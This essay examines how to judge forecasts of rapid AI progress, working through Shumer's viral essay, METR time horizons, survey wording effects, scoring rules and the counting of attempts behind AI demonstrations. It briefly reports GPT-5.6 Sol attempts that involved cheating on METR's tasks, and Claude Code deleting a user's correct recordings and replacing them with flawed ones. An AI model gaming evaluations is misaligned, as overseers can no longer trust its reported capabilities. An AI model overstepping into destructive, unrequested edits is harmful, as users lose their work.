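# Standards of evidence for forecasts of rapid AI progress

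## The dispute over accounts of fast AI progress

Forecasts of rapid AI progress claim that artificial intelligence will soon do much of the intellectual work that people now do, often within a few years. Company heads, researchers, investors and journalists make these forecasts, citing test scores, trend lines, demonstrations, or sometimes little more than their own experience from a week at work. AI advanced fast in 2026 on available measures, so sounding extreme is no reason to dismiss a forecast, but general progress does not prove any particular forecast right.

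Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening", published on 9 February 2026, is a useful starting case because many people read it and its critics made specific objections. Shumer is the co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. The essay drew more than 80 million views on X, according to Wikipedia's article on it and a reply by the lawyer Ralph Losey (2026).

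### Shumer's argument

In *Something big is happening in AI*, shortened for Fortune magazine, Shumer (2026) compares the current stage of AI to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas but most were not. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. Shumer thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase, before something much bigger than Covid.

Shumer's main evidence is his experience at work. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find it finished. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, then opens the app, clicks through it to test the features and revises what doesn't work. When Shumer tries the result, "it's usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding and correcting the AI as it worked.

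Shumer then argues that AI companies concentrated on code first because it helps them build the next AI, and that the same thing will now happen in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other work done at a screen. He reports that people who build these systems expect this within one to five years, and he repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear in that time. The original essay gave a shorter timeline than the Fortune version. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, quotes Shumer as saying that less than a year is more likely, where Fortune's edit has only "more disruption, and soon".

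The full essay also relies on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do with little human help, reports its results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Something Big Is Happening* (SeanZoR, 2026), a paraphrase of the whole essay, gives the figures Shumer used as about ten minutes a year earlier, then an hour, then several hours, then nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Shumer put the doubling time at seven months, perhaps falling to four, and extrapolated to days of independent work within a year, weeks within two years and month-long projects within three.

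The arithmetic is correct. Starting from five hours, a doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after one year and about 175 hours, roughly a working month, after three. A doubling every four months gives 40 hours, a working week, after one year. Whether the trend will continue and what the hours mean are separate questions.

The essay ends by advising readers to pay $20 a month for the best models, use them on real work for an hour a day, build up savings, be careful with new debt, and reconsider steering their children towards the standard professional careers.

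### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, is a prominent sceptic of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" and made several charges, some stronger than others.

Marcus's most damaging criticism is that Shumer gives no error data to support his claim that AI can build whole complex apps without corrections. Shumer's "usually perfect" could mean six apps in ten or ninety-nine in a hundred, and he doesn't say how many apps he asked for, how hard they were or how he checked them. Marcus also says that no AI system can reliably do every five-hour task that humans can do. This is true, but it is a very demanding standard, since no single human could do that either.

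Marcus also objects that Shumer cites METR's benchmark without mentioning its 50% criterion. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines the measure as the time humans typically take on tasks that models complete "with 50% success rate". "Nearly five hours" therefore means that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take humans that long, and a reader who doesn't know this will think the model is far more reliable than it is. The omission matters less for the trend. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, compares METR's curves at 50% and 80% success and finds shorter horizons at 80% but the same exponential shape.

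Marcus did not raise a further mistake in the METR passage, where Shumer treats the time horizon as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR (2026) had warned against that reading on 22 January, less than three weeks before the essay. The hours measure how long the task takes a person; the AI may need much less time, or may fail.

Marcus also charges that Shumer presents a test of coding as a test of work in general. The title of METR's paper supports him, since it specifies "software tasks". Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, who expects AI to transform office work by 2029, explains why the difference matters. Bad code often fails to compile, and programmers can write automatic tests for the rest, so an AI can practise millions of times against a clear signal and check its own work afterwards. No such check exists for a legal strategy or a treatment plan. Shumer says coding is ahead because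 companies chose to work on it first. If so, other fields should catch up once the companies turn to them, whereas Kahn's explanation implies that some will lag for longer however much effort goes in. Both explanations could be partly true, and Shumer's essay contains no evidence that would distinguish them.

Kahn does report evidence for Shumer's side. The best models of late 2025 matched human experts across a range of occupations on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. He discounts this result because human experts agreed with one another about the quality of the AI's work only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them only 66% of the time. He concludes that an automatic check might be wrong in a third of cases. This goes too far, because two experts can disagree about which of two reports is better without either making an error, and the grader's rate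 of agreement with human experts was only five percentage points lower than their rate of agreement with one another.

Marcus's remaining complaint is that Shumer left out relevant evidence, including a review of reasoning errors by researchers at Caltech and Stanford and another METR study, in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Marcus also cites users who had worse experiences, such as the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI. She found the coding tool Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted correct sound recordings from her app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Her experience is a fair answer to "usually perfect", but it is also an anecdote that Marcus picked. Like Shumer's account of his Monday, it gives little evidence about the overall failure rate.

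Marcus conceded that Shumer is "actually correct that something has changed recently" and that people can leave the newest systems to work alone for longer, a concession that readers on both sides tended to miss. He quoted a friend, a skilled programmer, who said that he too can now describe a program, leave the AI to work, and sometimes get the right answer. The friend thought this made the systems more dangerous, because people stop checking work that nearly always looks right. The two camps therefore agree on the direction of change. Much of their dispute is about whether the AI usually or only sometimes gets the right answer, and neither side supplied the success rate that would settle this.

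### How others responded, and how Shumer answered

Other critics objected to different parts of the essay. Losey, who has practised law for more than 45 years, disputed the claim that AI could pass the bar exam by 2023. He cited a re-analysis by Eric Martinez, which placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at around the 15th percentile on the written sections among people who had passed. That is a poor pass, but it does not show that the model failed. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but called the rest of the essay irresponsible. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes a wider argument over whether Shumer had written a warning or an advertisement.

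Shumer was noticeably more careful when he answered critics in interviews that same week. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he acknowledged the gap between what AI can do and what organisations actually use it for. He said that AI would not argue cases in court for years, and that junior lawyers might suffer while partners did well. He also offered another demonstration, in which he gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex a full specification and it deployed the software without checking back, but he did not say how often such attempts fail. The interview also covered his investments in AI companies, including the chip maker Etched. Those investments don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to want a count of failures.

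In a second interview, in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), Shumer defended extrapolating from code to other work by suggesting that today's model might be at "level 50" in code and "level 20" in law, and the next one at 100 and 50. These levels don't come from any measured scale. He added that AI might not affect a given reader within a year, "but at some point it will", which is a much weaker claim than the one in the essay. He also answered a taunt from a friend of Marcus's, passed on by Marcus, about why he hadn't let the AI write the essay. Shumer said he had used AI to interview him about his views, work on his phrasing and help edit, but had not simply told it to write the article. By TBPN Digest's account, he wrote the first draft himself.

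### Truth, support and action

The two sides often talk past each other because they don't separate three questions: whether Shumer's claim is true, whether his evidence supports it, and whether readers should act on it. Marcus mostly attacked the evidence. Many of Shumer's defenders replied that AI really was improving, which addresses the truth of the claim, and Shumer himself tended to fall back on the value of being prepared.

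Shumer says "we're not making predictions" but also warns readers that they are next, which is a prediction. It is not a *forecast*, which gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date, such as "a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow". Nobody can yet say whether Shumer was right about lawyers and accountants, because the five years have not passed and he never specified what would have to happen to them.

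One of Shumer's smaller claims has already been tested. He wrote that the models released on 5 February, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were a large step up that METR had not yet measured. His evidence was weak, just a few days of his own use with no tally of successes and failures. But METR later estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, as Fox reports, compared with nearly five for its predecessor. The 12-hour figure is noisy, but there is little doubt that the horizon rose, so Shumer's claim was true even though he argued for it badly. Sceptics can make the opposite error. The online post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected to people who drew straight lines through METR's data to predict very advanced AI before 2030. That was a reasonable worry, but in 2026 the post's author added, "It looks like I was wrong!" Growth had sped up, and according to *METR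 Time Horizons*, horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling in under four months. A weak argument for a claim leaves it about as likely as it was before anyone made the argument.

Whether the evidence supports the claim depends heavily on how the author chose it. A *selection effect* is the distortion that arises when someone chooses examples because of how they turned out. Shumer's successful apps may be typical of his work, or he may have chosen them because they succeeded, and readers cannot tell which from the essay.

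It also lacks a *base rate*, the past frequency of a given kind of event, which serves as a starting probability. A commuter whose train ran late on three of the last ten mornings should start from 30% for tomorrow. The past cases used to calculate a base rate are its *reference class*, and the choice of cases matters because all trains on the line may give a different figure from Monday trains in winter. The newsletter post *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* comes closest to offering a base rate. The post notes that people have expected AI to replace radiologists for nearly a decade while the number of radiologists grew, and that self-driving cars are still not everywhere. These are useful reminders, but two disappointments that a critic remembered are not a base rate either. A proper reference class would also include the technologies that spread faster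 than people expected.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly that humanity might not survive the next five years. Fortune (2026) reported the journalist Taylor Lorenz's complaint that he offered no "actual proof and receipts". Marcus (2026) was more patient this time. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he rejected the prediction but accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside those companies think. He judged some of Coxon's claims true, some speculative, and some outside Coxon's expertise. Shumer's essay deserves the same treatment, because he is a decent witness to his own work but a much weaker one on the future of medicine.

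Whether to act on a forecast depends on what the precautions cost as well as on how probable the forecast is. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes Shumer as saying, after his essay was published, that "even if there is a 20% chance", people deserve time to prepare. He is probably right about cheap precautions. A subscription costs $240 a year, so at 20% it pays for itself if it would save the reader more than $1,200 should the change come. At 2% it would have to save more than $12,000, although the tool may be worth having anyway. Losey and the newsletter's author both reject Shumer's timeline but still tell readers to use AI seriously.

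Leaving a profession, or steering a child away from one, is a much more serious step, and the difference between a 20% and a 2% chance could change the decision. A reader making that decision needs to know whether the forecaster has good *calibration*, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days for which it announced a 70% chance. Shumer's 20% was a hypothetical ("even if") rather than an estimate, and judging anyone's calibration requires a long run of forecasts with known outcomes.

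## Stating the claim so that it can be scored

Shumer claims, roughly, that AI now does the technical work of his job. Two people could watch him work for a month and still disagree about whether this is true, because "does" might mean that the AI can do the work, that it usually does, or that nobody pays a person for it any more. To turn the claim into a forecast, someone has to specify an event, a date, a probability and any conditions. They also need a *resolution criterion*, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened, and a person or body to apply it.

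### Capability, use and effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages of AI progress. First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people build it into widely used products and ordinary work. Finally, it measurably changes things like productivity and employment. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher might expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, to exist by 2030. An economist might expect no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

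Shumer's sentence splits in the same way. For a developer at a software firm, the three questions might look like this:

| | Event | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system on public sale completes at least 32 of 40 jobs, drawn at random from the firm's past year of work, from the original written brief and with no further help | By 31 December 2027 | Two senior developers from another firm, who don't know whether a person or the AI did each job |
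| Use at work | AI writes at least half of the code changes that the firm adopts, with no person editing them first | During December 2027 | An auditor with access to the firm's code records |
| Economic effect | The number of software developers employed in the US is at least 20% below its December 2026 level | December 2028 | The official employment statistics |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and another author could reasonably choose different ones before the results come in. A reader might assign the first event a probability of 80%, the second 40% and the third 5% without contradicting themselves. Shumer's story about leaving his computer for four hours is evidence mainly about the first event.

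The economic question needs the most care. A recession could cut employment by a fifth, so the forecaster should either add a condition (no recession before the date) or accept that the question measures the fall and not its cause. AI could also lower developers' pay or the price of software without changing the number of jobs.

The length of the gaps between the stages is in dispute. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both facts are compatible with fast adoption and a slow economic effect, which is a good reason to forecast adoption and economic effect separately.

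### The small print

A criterion that names a benchmark and a score can still fail to settle whether a forecast was right. OpenAI's Astra model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when testers gave it a particularly powerful harness, the set of tools a model can use to complete tasks. It scored 63% with the standard harness (Fortune, 2026). A forecast of "above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would be right or wrong depending on the harness, which the forecaster probably didn't think to specify.

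Scoring rules can matter even more. METR estimated the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, according to eWeek (2026).

Making a claim precise can change its meaning, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting sites such as Metaculus have to replace "AGI" with something they can verify, and that the replacement is usually narrower and easier to achieve. This probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. To interpret "AGI by 2033" on such a site, a reader needs to check what event the date refers to.

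The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most careful AGI question among recent surveys. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived if more than half of the panel agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

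The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and a median year of 2050 *if it happens at all*. Readers can easily miss that condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so these experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, not 50%. (This is rough, since it combines two medians.)

Using the panel as judge also means that its members are forecasting one another's future opinions. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say that a given scenario matched reality in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of the scenario. But expecting 23% of a panel to say that rapid progress has occurred is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute corrected its wording after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the problem.

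### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The best-known example of how forecasts depend on definitions is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, in what they described as the largest survey of its kind. They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation.

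The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of the first in 2047 and of the second only in 2116, so both sides in an argument about timelines can quote the same survey. These years are the midpoints of a distribution averaged over all respondents, not the middle respondent's answer, though many reports call them medians.

Slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless appeal to adoption when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together.

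Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the first question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the second, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and perhaps picturing particular jobs made them more cautious. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or had adoption in mind despite being told not to. The gap also appeared in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which respondents put full automation 122 years away, much later than high-level machine intelligence.

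The form of the question changed the answer even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers weighted them equally, and the 2047 estimate depends partly on that choice. Other surveys have found much larger effects. The 2025 critique of the expert panel mentions one on human extinction in which a change of wording altered the respondents' estimate by a factor of 750,000.

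The survey is still useful for tracking change because the researchers kept the wording the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The shift toward earlier dates is much better supported than either date.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI bases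 its claim on "our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result.

The definition also changed between March and September. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the same goal as a system that could take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself". By September the goal was a system that worked "under human direction". The length of the tasks stayed the same. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already spoken in March of work "that would take a person a few days". Most people would also expect an intern to need some direction.

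To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, even though this weakens its own case. Agents' unaided success rate at that length was 35% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The text of the September post gives no success rate for tasks of a few days, the length used in the definition.

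OpenAI's claim is probably true under the September wording. Under the March wording, whether it is true depends on how many problems count as "a small number" and how often the system has to solve them, and nobody had specified either.

An outside judge would have needed a criterion written in October 2025, and later access to the work. The criterion might have read: "By 30 September 2026, an OpenAI system completes at least 25 of 50 tasks, drawn at random from research requests that staff expect to take two to five days, with no human input after the first brief. Three researchers from outside the company grade the results." The judge would also need a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to grade its agents' work and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. A budget limit and human interns' results on the same tasks would also help.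 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, made that comparison informally when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His preference is interesting evidence, but it isn't an independent assessment.

OpenAI had already struggled with the same problem in its contract with Microsoft, which once provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to make that clause workable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too loose to settle a dispute between two companies. According to press reports, the parties then agreed on a test of whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025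 they introduced an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in April 2026 they apparently dropped the clause. An accountant can check profits, but they are a poor measure of intelligence, and a panel that considers the right question has to rely on its members' judgement.

### Words that nobody can score

Altman's "plausible" would have been consistent with either outcome. "Could", "may" and "might" are also too vague to score, because they are compatible with both a 5% chance and a 95% chance. No future event could refute a forecast without a date, such as Shumer's "at some point it will". Verbs such as "transform", "disrupt" and "replace" sound definite but don't specify how many jobs, or how much of each job, would have to change. Sceptics make similarly vague claims. "AI will hit a wall" has no date or measure, and "AI doesn't really reason" lets the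 speaker raise the standard whenever a system meets it.

Shifting definitions are harder to spot, because each version may be reasonable. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is a current example. In October 2025 Altman described it as "a true automated AI researcher" and said that the company would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's human researchers. A system could meet the second description but fall far short of the first. Anyone who wants to score this goal should write down a criterion now.

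### Scoring the probability

Once an event has a probability and a clear outcome, simple arithmetic gives the forecaster a score. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The logarithmic score, or log loss, depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

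Log loss = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Lower is better on both.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 90% does more than twice as badly as the one who said 60%, on either score.

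Under both the Brier score and log loss, forecasters expect the lowest, and therefore best, score when they announce the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 60% chance but announces 90% to sound decisive. By their own belief, they should expect a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Announcing 60% would give them an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, a person who believes *q* and announces *p* expects a Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. The expected log loss is also higher for the exaggerated forecast, at 0.98 compared with 0.67 for the honest one.

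Not every scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for an honest forecast of 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a wrong forecast of 99% scores almost the same (0.98) as a wrong forecast of 99.9% (0.998). The log losses for these forecasts are 4.61 and 6.91, and a wrong forecast of 100% has an infinite log loss. Log loss is therefore the better choice when the difference between "very unlikely" and "almost impossible" matters.

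A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event correctly given a 60% chance will still fail to happen four times in ten. Comparisons between forecasters are fair only when they answer the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 for a long time, so a forecaster who makes one should also make some forecasts for nearer dates.

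### When the author offers a scenario

Some authors would reply that they are describing a scenario and never meant it to be scored. Sarma and colleagues make a good case for this kind of writing. They point out that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. They also argue that officials learn little from a bare probability, such as 20%, about whether anything they do would change the odds.

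That defence is fair for a scenario used as a planning tool, but not for one used to persuade readers that something will happen by a certain year. A scenario should state its assumptions and what the author expects if they hold. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues did this when they forecast the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050. They expected 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 57% if moderate and 55% if rapid, compared with 62.6% in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Researchers can score whichever forecast has its condition met and discard the other two, provided someone has defined "rapid" in advance.

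The author should also say roughly how likely the scenario is, or say that they have no estimate, and name early signs that would show whether events are following it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI that has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. The first needs only a list of projects and a success rate, but the second would need a much more exact definition, because otherwise the companies doing the research could decide for themselves when they had reached it.

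## Counting the attempts behind a demonstration

The evidence for fast AI progress is often a demonstration, such as a proof of a hard theorem or Shumer's app, which the AI finished while he was away from his computer. Before a demonstration reaches a reader, someone has chosen the task, perhaps after others went badly, and decided to report the result. They may also have run the system many times, tried several models, or corrected mistakes along the way. Each of these choices can make the system look better than it is, even if everyone involved is honest. For example, people who try a new tool on ten jobs tend to talk about the one that amazed them.

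### What repeated attempts do

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next no more or less likely. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a system succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Its owner will therefore usually have a success to show after enough attempts.

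| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The arithmetic is the same when many people share the attempts. Twenty companies that try five times each also make 100 attempts. At a 2% success rate, about two of the twenty will succeed on average. If only those two publish, the public sees two impressive demonstrations and no failures, even though each of the two companies left out at most four failed attempts.

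The formula assumes one value of *p*, but *p* varies a great deal between real tasks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on unsolved mathematical problems. It solved five, succeeding in 14 of its 20 attempts on them, and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. The success rate over all these attempts was about 7%, which would have predicted about 12 successes among the 172. More attempts help a lot on problems within a system's range but may not help at all on problems outside it.

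### "Can" and "usually does"

How much the failures matter depends on the claim. One verified success is enough to show that an AI system *can* settle an open conjecture. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which does not give a number. The conjecture would still be false even if the model had failed on 500 others. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes results like this one as an "existence proof".

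Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case in which failed attempts don't weaken a result. Lean, a programming language, lets a computer check every step of a proof. People still have to make sure that the theorem written in Lean is the one they care about, but once Lean accepts the proof, a sceptic can't cast doubt on the theorem by counting the failed attempts.

Successes can't support the claim that AI systems *usually* solve problems of this kind unless the reader also knows the number of failures. Shumer's "usually perfect" was a claim about frequency, and so are most claims about jobs, because an employer needs to know how often the work will be right.

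Failed attempts also add to the cost of a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 for each attempt, and their best model succeeded about 3% of the time, so they put the price of a solution at roughly $10,000. They suggest that this may be modest for an important open problem. Such a low success rate is workable because Lean rejects bad proofs automatically. Otherwise, an expert would have to read 97 wrong proofs to find three right ones. A 3% success rate can therefore be very useful in mathematics or programming, where answers can often be checked automatically, but useless in law.

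### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. He deleted the post after a backlash, eWeek reports.

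GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Scientific American describes how a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and got a reference to a published answer. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI on leave from a university, then used it to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to eleven. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, as he pointed out at the time. The label had misled people before AI was involved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them years after they were actually solved.

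Counting the attempts would not have exposed this mistake, because GPT-5 did succeed ten times. It succeeded at searching the literature, which is useful but much easier than proving something new.

By early 2026, models were writing their own proofs. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao called the solution to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Soon afterwards, someone found an older solution to that problem too, although Tao had judged the model's proof to be "rather different" from earlier work.

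Tao was more worried about unreported failures. In a social media post, he called the bias against disclosing negative results one of the biggest obstacles to working out how often AI tools succeed. People who try a tool on an open problem and make no progress have little reason to say so, and if they do, few others will share the post. He praised Paata Ivanisvili's new database of AI attempts, built with Mehmet Mars Seven. It showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, close to the 2% in the example above.

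That figure is an average for the models of early 2026 over problems that vary widely in difficulty. Tao also warned, according to The Decoder, that many of the easier Erdős problems had never received serious study. A problem that stood for fifty years before an AI solved it may have stayed open because no one was working on it.

Even with a complete count of attempts, people can disagree about how to count the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a trial in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems because some problems have several parts or variants. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved, so a press release could honestly report nine, seven or four successes.

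### Fixing the problems in advance

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a test called First Proof that avoided several of these difficulties. It consisted of ten questions from their own research, which they had answered but never published, so no system could look up the answers. Everyone also knew beforehand that successes would be counted out of ten.

In the organisers' own trial, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems. Only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. Anyone who relied on the models' confidence would have counted ten successes instead of two.

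OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried all ten questions with an internal model. OpenAI first thought that six of its proofs were probably right, then lowered the count to five after mathematicians found possible gaps. Comparing that five with the score of two isn't fair, because the rules did not allow people to help the models, and The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted theirs and kept no clear record of the exchanges. The company later said it had a method that would produce similar results without the help, but it had tried this on only one proof. Although First Proof fixed the number of problems, the number of attempts and the amount of help behind OpenAI's entry remained unknown.

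In the second round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This is a much better test and a much stronger result, but the seven combines the successes of four systems. One system may have solved all seven, or each may have solved only one or two. Readers need the separate scores to judge what a single system can do.

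Adamczewski and Bloom also fixed the number of attempts. In August 2026 Bloom chose the 68 open conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with the same $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with bigger budgets and other settings brought Astra's total to five and cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom left these out of the score. Both numbers are informative as long as nobody reports the five as the result of one attempt per conjecture.

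### The Mythos exploit rate

A success rate can also mislead readers who don't know what it measures. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos, which was not yet public, turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of attempts. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 1%. The podcast host Rob Wiblin repeated both figures in a widely read summary, which a critic called selective and misleading.

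The critic was right that Anthropic's test imitated Firefox but left out some of its important defences, and that nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two bugs, which the browser's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs from the test, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The 72% therefore came from many attempts but very few separate bugs, and it would be badly wrong to conclude from it that Mythos could exploit most bugs in a finished browser.

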